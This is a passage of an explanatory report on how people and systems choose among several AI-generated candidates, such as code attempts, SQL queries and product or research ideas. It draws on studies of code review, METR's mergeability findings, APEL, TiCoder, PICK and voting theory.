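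At least 39% of reviewers missed each fault, even when it was in the better position. Of the 106 reviewers, 30 found neither fault. The files were only 44 to 63 lines long, and most of the reviewers programmed for a living. The researchers excluded people who left no comments and spent under ten minutes on the review, which probably raised the detection rates.

These results give a rough idea of how well such reviewers would choose. Suppose a reviewer compares a correct version with one that contains the discount fault. She picks the correct one if she finds the fault and chooses at random otherwise. She then picks correctly 80% of the time when the fault is in the first file and 68% when it is in the last. By the formula for two candidates, the captured gain falls from 61% to 36%. This assumes that she never sees a fault where there is none and reads both versions as carefully as participants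 read one, so real choices would probably be worse.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files listed later received fewer comments. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2, but it remained when they accounted for the size of each file's changes and whether it contained tests. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so whether reviewers notice a fault may depend partly on what an agent named the file.

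Reviewers may not notice this effect. After the experiment, about three quarters of participants said a fault's position hadn't affected whether they found it. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) later surveyed 1,355 professional developers about file order in general. Almost 64% worried that the usual order might cause them to miss bugs, and only 10% considered alphabetical order the best. About two thirds wanted to be able to change the order. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether another order would help reviewers find more faults.

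None of this research tested the effect of the order in which whole solutions are shown, but a person who reads four attempts in a row may well read the fourth less carefully. An interface could show them in random order so that the same model's work doesn't always come last.

#### Security faults

Security faults are harder to catch by trying a program, because ordinary customers don't attack it. Another model can catch many of them by reviewing the code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), each AI model checked its own programs for security faults. A mathematical checking tool had already proved all 89 programs vulnerable. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19, or 21%.

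All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. The result gives a false acceptance rate but no true acceptance rate, so it can't show whether such reviews would help choose among attempts. The models also knew to look for security faults, but human reviewers often don't. Figures for how often people miss security faults in AI-written changes are hard to find, and the 21% is not a substitute for them.

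### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A program can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for the project it belongs to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this problem in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the developers' tests for those tasks. Its solutions passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

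METR's staff then examined 15 solutions by hand, one per task, and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even a solution that wasn't ready to merge might have saved time.

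The sample was tiny, and METR's staff did not maintain either project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study in which four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether an agent has fixed a real reported problem. Of the 296, 265 had passed those tests.

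The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected changes for poor style, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the reported problem.

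If the 47 human changes were all good, 68% estimates how often maintainers accept good changes. With so few changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, METR's method puts the share of good changes at 50%. But if they accept 10% of bad changes, only 41% are good. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have made 68% too high and the adjusted figures for AI too low.

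METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so the proportions probably don't hold for current agents. The study found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and METR doesn't seem to have repeated it with models from 2026.

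How much the gap matters depends on the project. METR notes that large, mature projects need high standards of documentation and formatting because hundreds of people work on them. If the café owner is the only user, she may not care about either, although whoever repairs the program next year will. But she does need the program to do its main job, and tests can miss failures in that too.

For a best-of-N pipeline, it would be more useful to know how often at least one of several attempts is fit to merge. The March 2026 study ran five models on the same 95 problems, so anyone with its data could calculate this for a set-up much like Cursor's. Having a maintainer review the attempts would then show how often an expert picks a mergeable one when there is one. Cursor's earlier judge didn't optimise for style or design, so it would not have accounted for some of the reasons maintainers rejected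 working code.

### What programmers do with several suggestions

GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, could display up to ten suggestions in a separate pane. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) studied how 20 programmers used it, 15 from universities and five from industry. Most opened the pane when they weren't sure how to approach a task. Some took a single line from one suggestion, and others combined parts of several.

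One participant reported usually reading the first suggestion closely, then looking for similar ones that fixed its problems. Another assumed that Copilot ranked its suggestions from best to worst. Barke and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. The evidence comes from only a couple of people, and reading one suggestion closely can still be better than skimming ten, as long as the reader is willing to reject it.

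Five participants disliked the separate pane because it gave them more to keep in mind. One of them spent a long time trying to tell the suggestions apart and wanted the tool to highlight the differences. These participants were programmers looking at short pieces of code. Today's agents may change many files in each attempt, so comparing attempts is probably harder now.

#### When repetition is a good sign

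Participants also trusted code more if it appeared in several suggestions. One participant was using an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) to connect programs over a network. Several suggestions called the same library function, so the participant accepted the first suggestion, reasoning that Copilot must have seen the pattern often.

That is a reasonable inference about Copilot, but it doesn't show that the code is right. Repetition helps rule out random slips, because a model is unlikely to make the same slip in all five suggestions. It doesn't rule out a mistake the model has learned, which could appear in all five.

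Suppose a model has learned the right function for 90% of tasks and an outdated one for the other 10%. Each suggestion has a 90% chance of using the learned function and a 10% chance of containing a random slip instead. A single suggestion is then right 81% of the time. If five suggestions agree, they are right about 90% of the time. The same is true of fifty, because the model would repeat an outdated function just as consistently as a right one.

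Repetition is therefore most informative for common tasks with well-known libraries, where a model's mistakes are mostly slips. It is less informative when a library has changed recently, and it does not help when the request omits a requirement. If the café owner forgets to mention that staff get a discount too, every attempt will leave out the staff discount.

Copilot's pane made repetition harder to interpret because it showed only unique suggestions. If the model had produced one answer eight times and two others once each, the user would have seen three suggestions, with no indication that one was more common. She could still notice when the same function appeared in several different suggestions, as in the networking example.

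Cursor's command sends the task to several models, and agreement among them should be more informative than agreement among several attempts by one model. But different models also share mistakes, as Iyengar found with model judges. Running the code is an easy way to catch some of these mistakes. Calling a function that no longer exists, for example, usually stops the program with an error. But a discount that skips level 2 runs without an error in every version that contains it.

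### Who checks AI-written code

Surveys suggest that many professionals try to read what an agent writes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers planned new features themselves or revised the agent's plan, then reviewed its output closely. It cites an earlier study in which 75% of participants reported reading every line of AI-written code, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults they caught. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people whose only task was to review five short files still missed many faults.

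In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 at work. In the survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. About 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts developers who have ever accepted a bug, so it grows with the amount of code they accept. If only one accepted change in 200 contained a subtle bug, a developer who had accepted 1,000 changes would have a 99% chance of having accepted at least one. The survey's comparison between developers is more useful. Those who reported reading code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, and senior developers didn't reliably understand the code better. But these are self-reports, and careful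 readers may differ from others in ways that also reduce bugs.

There is less evidence about people with little or no programming experience. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared 162 people in three groups by experience. Experience affected how they worked with AI-written code but had little effect on how they perceived it. The groups wanted broadly the same improvements, above all more reliable code, and clearer explanations of what it does. If beginners are about as confident as experts but check less well, they are more likely to miss plausible errors. An explanation would help a beginner most if it described something she could test, such as the price for each type of customer. She might believe a description of how the code works without being able to check it.

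#### Choosing between parallel attempts

No published study seems to measure how often users of Codex or Cursor pick the best of several attempts, whether or not they can read code. The closest is *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), in which 16 users of coding agents each supplied a recording of one of their sessions. A program imitated the user and replayed part of the session with three agents, for up to three turns each. The participants then compared the replays side by side and ranked the agents without knowing which was which.

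Fifteen of the 16 said they had learned something new from the replays, and 14 expected the comparison to be useful when they next chose how to work with an agent. The most common lesson, drawn by 12 of them, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. They may be right, but a person who can't see the faults in the cheaper model's code would reach the same conclusion. To find out whether the cheaper model was good enough, the researchers would have needed to check the code independently and compare the results with the rankings.

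OpenAI and Cursor could presumably record which attempt each user applies. That would show whether people favour the first attempt or follow the parent agent's comments. Finding out whether the chosen code was right would require testing the rejected attempts as well.

Without such data, a simple calculation shows what the café owner can expect if she can only try each version. Suppose 50% of an agent's attempts are right, 30% have a visible fault (such as a button that does nothing) and 20% have a hidden one (such as the missing discount). She asks for four attempts, tries them all, rejects those with visible faults and picks at random from the rest.

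A non-expert who can't read code but tries each program before choosing gets a correct one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt and 94% for a perfect selector. Trying the programs therefore achieves nearly half of the possible gain. More attempts would barely help, because she has almost reached her precision ceiling, which is the share of correct programs among those that seem to work when she tries them. The chance that her program has a hidden fault also rises from 20% to 28%, because she has rejected the programs with obvious faults.

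She can raise the limit on how well she chooses by making hidden faults visible. If she runs every version for a customer at each loyalty level and compares the prices, the version that charges level 2 customers full price will stand out.

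## Choosing database queries by their outputs

The café owner could catch the faulty loyalty program by trying a customer at level 2, but first she had to think of that customer. A computer can search for her, looking for a case where the candidate programs give different results. She then only has to say which result is right, without reading any code.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built APEL, a system of this kind for database queries. Many organisations keep their data in tables and search them with SQL, a language that most of their staff can't read. A language model can translate an English question into SQL, but it may produce several translations that all look right. APEL lets people choose a query by choosing among the answers the queries return.

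### Two students called Alice

Suppose someone asks for the first names of students who have both cat and dog pets, and the model returns two queries:

- Query A lists the first names of all dog owners and the first names of all cat owners, then returns the names that are on both lists.
- Query B finds the students who own both kinds of pet, then returns their first names.

Zhong and colleagues note that even experts find it hard to see the mistake in the code for Query A. On many databases the two queries return the same names. They differ on this one:

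| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

Query A returns "Alice" because that name is on both lists. Query B returns nothing. Anyone can see that neither Alice owns both pets, so the person picks the empty answer. Her choice counts against Query A, though she may not know that its mistake was matching names instead of students.

Empty answers can confuse people, so APEL favours databases on which the likely queries return something. Adding a third student, Ben, with a cat and a dog would do this: Query A would return Alice and Ben, and Query B only Ben. APEL also tries to avoid odd coincidences, such as two people with the same name, but here the coincidence separates the queries. The system drops such preferences when it can't find a useful database otherwise.

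### How APEL chooses its questions

For each English question, APEL sampled 4,000 queries from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. It discarded those that didn't run, grouped queries that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases, and kept the most common groups, up to 16. A group's share of the sample became its prior probability, the system's initial estimate of how likely the group was to be right.

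When someone picks an output, APEL updates each group's probability by Bayes' theorem:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this pick if the group is right.

The system initially assumes that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. With two outputs, a random pick is right half the time, so the assumed accuracy is 85%. Suppose Query A starts with a 60% probability of being correct and Query B with 40%, and someone picks Query B's output. Query B's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and Query A's becomes 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so Query B's probability rises to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09), or 79%. If a second person independently agrees, it rises to 96%. A stricter system would have eliminated Query A after the first answer, but then one careless click could permanently eliminate the right query.

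APEL chooses the database with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy before the question is answered minus the average entropy afterward. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the groups' probabilities. It is 0 when one group is certain and 1 when two are equally likely.

Four groups with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Suppose the person answering makes no mistakes. If the first group gives one output on a database and the other three give another, the answer is equally likely to leave only the first group, with an entropy of 0, or the other three, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average is 0.75 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A database on which only the last group differs has an expected gain of 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably confirm that an unlikely group is wrong. A database on which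 all four agree has no gain. If people are right only 85% of the time, the expected gain from the first database falls from 1 bit to 0.39, which is why APEL may need several answers.

The database must also be small enough to check by eye, so APEL allows at most 30 records. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one and repeatedly removes 5% of its records while trying to preserve the information gain. The person then sees the English question, the small database, up to six outputs in random order and a "none of the above" option. She makes at most three such choices for each English question.

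### Results with 11 non-programmers

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students worked on 240 questions from Spider, a benchmark in which database experts had written a query for each English question. The databases they saw had about eight records on average.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Original experts | Ceiling |
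|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students' success rate could not exceed the coverage of the 16 groups, which was 88%. With Codex's first choice as the baseline, at 59%, the students' 75% captured (75 − 59)/(88 − 59), or 55%, of the possible gain.

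That figure comes from combining several people's answers. An average of 2.5 students answered questions about each query, and individually they picked the right output 72% of the time. APEL gave less weight to students who often disagreed with the others and with Codex. When the researchers instead used one randomly chosen student's answers and eliminated every query that conflicted with them, accuracy was 67%, a captured gain of 28%. A café owner working alone should expect a result closer to this one.

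Zhong and colleagues also simulated a respondent who always picked the output of the original expert's query. Accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. The maximum possible was 94%, so the simulated respondent captured 86% of the possible gain, compared with 55% for the human respondents. Human mistakes probably explain much of this difference, but the simulation also covered more questions and treated the experts' queries as correct.

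For the human study, the researchers had corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries. One expert query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned a single name even if two people were equally young. Another counted each singer's concerts but left out singers who had given none. A small table makes such mistakes obvious, though they are easy to miss in the code. Two of the researchers made the corrections using APEL itself, which could favour the method, although they kept the original query wherever the question was ambiguous. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that expert errors remain a problem in the two newer benchmarks it audited.

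The study had no group that chose among the queries by reading them, so it can't show how much it helped to ask people about outputs instead. Two later studies made that comparison for other kinds of code.

### Approving tests instead of reading code

TiCoder, described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), applies a similar idea to ordinary programs. A language model writes both candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates evenly between pass and fail. The user says whether a correct program should pass that test, and TiCoder removes the candidates whose result doesn't match.

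Suppose a user wants a program that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". Some candidates also accept "aa_bb_cc". TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the program should accept that string, and removes those candidates if the user says no.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one without TiCoder, one approving or rejecting tests, and one supplying the expected output. Each task had five candidates, exactly one of them correct, and participants could run the code. They answered correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when they approved or rejected tests. When they supplied outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not a statistically clear improvement over working without TiCoder. Participants also found the work less demanding with TiCoder, and it didn't take them noticeably longer.

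A random pick from five would be right 20% of the time, so the captured gain rose from 25% to 80%. Removing candidates can't explain all of the increase, because the tests eliminated only one or two of the five, and a random pick from the rest would be right at most a third of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave people something concrete to reason about and a starting point for tests of their own.

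The sample was small, with 15 answers per condition, and all the participants could read code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a later article by one of the researchers, calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia.

Asking people to approve a proposed answer can help them avoid mistakes, but it can also lead them to accept a plausible wrong answer. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the test had proposed it. APEL reduces this risk by showing the competing outputs together without recommending one.

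TiCoder also eliminates candidates after a single answer, so one wrong answer about a test removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

In simulations with a user who never made a mistake, most of the benefit came from the first test. On a set of short Python tasks, one version of GPT-4 was right 67% of the time without selection, 82% after one test and 84% after five. At least one of 100 candidates was correct on 87% of the tasks.

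### Judging examples compared with reading candidates

The most direct evidence comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool, PICK, shows people pairs of examples on which the candidates differ and asks them to accept or reject each example. It drops a candidate after two answers against it. An early version dropped a candidate after only one, and many participants eliminated every candidate.

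The researchers tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns that specify which strings of text to accept) and on rules about who may view or edit files. One group of 50 people read the candidates and chose one. Two other groups of 50 judged examples, but only one of these groups could see the candidates on the screen.

| Task | Reading candidates | Judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60–72% |
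| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66–84% |
| Dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 66–70% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66–70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 66–68% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60–64% |

Judging examples gave higher accuracy on every task, though the differences for variable names and servers could be due to chance. Seeing the candidates made no clear difference.

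In the first task, the pattern had to accept words of at least two letters with a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 readers chose a pattern that accepts only words with an even number of letters, so it wrongly rejects "aba". Experience with regular expressions didn't reliably prevent mistakes. Of the 13 readers who used them regularly, none got both the first task and the dates right.

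The dates task tested whether people would notice that every candidate was wrong. PICK users did much better, but this may be partly because they tend to reject every candidate. On the access rules, where one candidate was right, they were two to four times as likely as readers to reject them all. Prasad and colleagues consider this an advantage because having no answer is safer than adopting one that is subtly wrong.

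PICK can require many judgements. In a third language, which describes how a system behaves over time, participants who reached the right formula had made a median of 8 to 16 judgements, depending on the task. The participants were crowdworkers who were not assumed to have training in the language, and 56% of their answers were right, compared with about 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. But the crowdworkers chose from a list that included the right formula, while the trained people wrote their own.

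### Newer models and remaining ambiguity

Codex is long out of date, and a current model would probably get many more of the 240 questions right on its first attempt, so selection would add less. The system would still need to ask the user, because some requests have more than one reasonable meaning. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One program keeps a single 2, and another removes both. Either could be what the user wants, and she can tell which by looking at the two results.

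Some newer systems have a language model answer the questions. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) has one compare the outputs of competing programs, two at a time. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) builds tiny databases much as APEL does, then keeps the query whose output matches the model's own answer. In one example, one query gives a loan's district as "Prerov" and the other gives "north Moravia", which is the region. The model answers "Prerov", so the system keeps the first query. This takes no human time, and a model may find it easier to work out an answer on a tiny table than to judge the query. But if the request is ambiguous, the model can only guess what the user meant, and it may repeat the misreading that produced the wrong query.

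Other systems also ask the user, but in words. *AmbiSQL* (2025) offers multiple-choice questions to people who don't know SQL. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure as APEL to choose which ambiguity to clear up first. On 290 questions where the model was unsure, this gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the system chose its clarifying questions at random. Simulated users gave the answers, so the result doesn't show whether people would understand the clarifying questions. One was whether "after 2020" means "> 2020" or "≥ 2020". A non-expert might find it easier to say whether an employee shown as having joined in June 2020 belongs on the list.

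### When there is no easy question

In APEL's human study, 12% of the questions had no correct query to select. One question was which recording company was founded earliest, but the database recorded only when each orchestra was founded. The correct response was that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but APEL had no way to record that response.

Even when the candidates include a correct query, the example must be easy to judge, and a small database doesn't guarantee that. Some of APEL's questions required sums such as 170,115 + 50,456. Others were vague, such as one that required a student to count Kyle's friends when the table had two Kyles. Someone asking her own question would usually know which Kyle she meant, so this problem may be smaller in real use. Some questions also tested differences that could never matter. Sorting people from youngest to oldest should give the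 same order whether the query uses age or date of birth, but APEL could separate the two queries with an impossible table in which someone's age contradicted their date of birth.

Some differences between queries show up only in large databases. Suppose the café owner wants a list of customers who have placed more than 100 orders, and one query also includes those with exactly 100. Its output differs from the right query's only if the database has a customer with exactly 100 orders. If each order is a record, that is well over APEL's limit of 30 records, and she would have to count the orders. A designer could avoid this by changing 100 to 3 in the request and in both queries, but that won't work for every difference. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of their studies partly because a query's output makes sense only alongside the tables it came from, whereas a date or a file request can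 be judged by itself.

Outside programming, it is often hard to find out what each candidate would do. If the owner is choosing between two drafts of a supply contract, she can probably say, if asked, who should pay when a delivery arrives five days late. But no program can run the two clauses to find out who would pay under each, so a lawyer or a model has to interpret them and may get it wrong. For the shop owners in Kenya, even a well-chosen example would not have been enough, because the effect of a discount depended on their customers.

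## Choosing ideas with crowds and panels

A new product idea, like a discount in a Kenyan shop, has to be tried before anyone knows how good it is. The people choosing usually have only a paragraph of text to go on, and building the product may take months. A company that launches one product a year needs only one excellent idea, so the quality of the ideas it rejects doesn't matter.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) theorize in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that the quality of the idea a group ends up with depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell them apart. Suppose every idea in one pool scores 5 out of 10, while in another pool half score 9 and half score 1. Both pools average 5, but someone who draws two ideas at random from the varied pool and always keeps the better one gets 7 on average.

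A weak selector gets much less from that variety. Her picks average 5.4 if she chooses the better of two unequal ideas 60% of the time, and 5 if she tosses a coin. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, advise innovators to seek variance because they can always discard a bad idea, but innovators can do this only if they can recognise a bad idea.

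### Judging one's own ideas

Girotra and colleagues tested how well groups of four judge their own ideas. Each group generated ideas for 30 minutes, either together throughout or alone first and then together. The groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas, and better ones on average. The researchers then compared each group's ranking of its own ideas with dozens of outside ratings of each idea's business value and with a survey of whether consumers would buy the product.

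Even in the best case, the correlation between a group's ranking and the outside ratings was below 0.2. By the earlier formula for quality by degree, a selector at that level gets less than a fifth of what a perfect selector would. Groups whose members first worked alone lost much of their advantage when they selected ideas. They had generated clearly better top ideas, but the five they selected were not detectably better in business value than the other groups' five.

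Ratings people gave while still working alone predicted the outside ratings better than either kind of group ranking did. Girotra and colleagues suspect that something about group interaction makes judgement worse. But nobody built the products, so the outside ratings were also opinions.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Perhaps specialists who judge other people's ideas do better. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) each wrote a research idea. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 of each 4,000 (5%) were not duplicates. The agent ranked these and put forward the top ones.

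In one study, a language model rewrote AI and human proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the AI. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. They may also have found the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

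| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. Someone choosing by expected effectiveness would have preferred the AI ideas, which led by 1.2 points, but the human ideas were 0.7 points ahead after the work was done.

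The human ideas' lead after execution is uncertain. When each idea counts once, the difference is not statistically significant on any score. It is significant on most scores if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't. Si and colleagues say they lack the statistical power to confirm their registered prediction that the final scores would differ. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

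The researchers assigned ideas at random, so the fall in the AI ideas' scores is not the usual disappointment after picking the option with the highest estimate. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the later reviewers were not harsher about everything. People spent less time carrying out AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, but reviewers found the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, with code of equal quality.

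For individual ideas, the early scores also correlated only weakly with the later scores in most cases, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. If that held generally, choosing the AI idea rated most exciting early on would be worse than choosing one at random, but 24 ideas are too few to establish that.

Models much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet show a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six current models with research papers published in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals were closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a published paper describes an idea that someone has already made work.

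### Novelty and polish

Research on innovation mostly describes a bias against new ideas. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that even people who say they want creativity tend to associate novelty with impracticality and uncertainty. Judges with many ideas to read are also less likely to favour very novel ones.

Large crowds can share this bias. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of Artbreeder, a site where people create pictures by remixing existing ones. Across 130,882 chains of remixes, users preferred to start from simpler, less novel pictures, even though remixes of more novel ones were more popular. Popularity isn't the same as quality, however.

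The reviewers in the 2024 study made a mistake closer to the opposite. They rated the AI ideas as more novel and more exciting, but both scores fell after someone carried out the ideas. Researchers are trained to look for novelty, so they may reward it where a product manager would hesitate. An idea can also be new because it is weak. In *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper fared worst.

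De Freitas and colleagues report that judges who assess feasibility before novelty select ideas that are better on average but vary less than those selected by judges who assess novelty first. A company that can test ten ideas cheaply and keep the best might therefore ask about novelty first. A café owner who can afford to try only one new product should probably start with feasibility.

Judges may also mistake fluent writing for a good idea. Length may have a similar effect. *Can AI Help in Ideation?* cites a 2021 paper by Kornish and Jones whose title states that verbosity increases the perceived creativity of raw ideas.

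The most direct test found no effect from writing style. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas for student products costing under $50 with ideas from people. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10% by consumers' intention to buy. To test whether better writing explained this, the researchers had an AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style, but this made no meaningful difference to purchase intent. Consumers reading short product descriptions may care less about style than a panel reading long proposals.

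De Freitas and colleagues recommend putting all ideas into a common format before anyone scores them, so that polish doesn't influence the judges. This is sensible and easy, but Si and colleagues did it in 2024, and their reviewers still gave the AI ideas a lead that later disappeared. A common format can't remove a plausible error in the idea itself, such as a method that sounds as if it should work but doesn't.

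### When more votes help

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges. The Condorcet jury theorem gives the conditions under which this works. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is right. If each voter is right with the same probability q, independently of the others, and q is above 0.5, a majority is right more often than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if q is above 0.5 and zero if q is below 0.5.

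With three voters and q = 0.6, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 11 voters it is right 75% of the time, and with 101 voters 98%.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but they are right 75% of the time on three quarters of the choices and 15% of the time on the rest, where the wrong option looks better to most people. Three voters then reach 64.8%, exactly as before, so a trial with panels of three could not reveal the difference. But 101 voters reach only 75%, because they almost always get the deceptive choices wrong.

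Many people can make the same error. In one of the pattern-reading tasks set by Prasad and colleagues, 19 of 50 people chose the same wrong pattern, while 11 chose the right one. A vote among them would have picked the wrong pattern, and adding more people like them would have made that result more certain.

Averaging scores has the same limit. Suppose one judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.2, about the best that the groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment managed. If judges' errors are independent, the average of ten judges' scores correlates at 0.54. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the average correlates at 0.27, and adding more judges cannot raise the correlation above 0.28. Youngblood and colleagues warn that people's choices become correlated when many of them rely on the same model to propose and rank ideas. A crowd that consults one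 chatbot may therefore be no more accurate than a few independent judges.

#### Voting on one candidate at a time

Panels often vote on whether to accept each idea, instead of choosing between two. Let τ₁ and f₁ be one judge's true and false acceptance rates, and let τₖ and fₖ be the rates for a majority of k judges. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

fₖ/f₁ > τₖ/τ₁,

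which means that it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones.

A majority vote can be worse than a single judge at separating good ideas from bad ones, even if the judges are independent. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of good ideas and 70% of bad ones. A majority accepts 97% of the good ideas and 78% of the bad ones, so the ratio of the two rates falls from 1.29 to 1.24. Each judge wrongly accepts most bad ideas, and the majority vote amplifies that error.

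Requiring all three judges to agree would work better here. The panel would accept 73% of good ideas and 34% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.1. It would reject more good ideas, but that matters less for a contest with hundreds of entries than for a team with five ideas. Unanimity helps less if all three judges mistake the same bad ideas for good ones.

Iyengar's own evidence comes from AI judges. On competition mathematics, the majority of nine verdicts accepted 5% more wrong answers than a single verdict did, and 3% more right ones. Using the majority lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but hardly changed the average ceiling. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, which added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates per question. An organiser can't tell in advance whether a panel will help, but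 can find out by comparing one judge's acceptance rates with a panel's on candidates whose quality is known.

### Screening contest entries

Companies that invite the public to submit ideas can receive thousands, and AI has made entering such contests easier, as *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) notes. Whether a crowd can replace an expert jury depends partly on the subject. Gimpel, Laubacher and Probost (2025) point out in *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* that the problems companies put to the public often require little specialised knowledge. On a specialised problem, most voters may be wrong more often than right, in which case the jury theorem implies that adding more such voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

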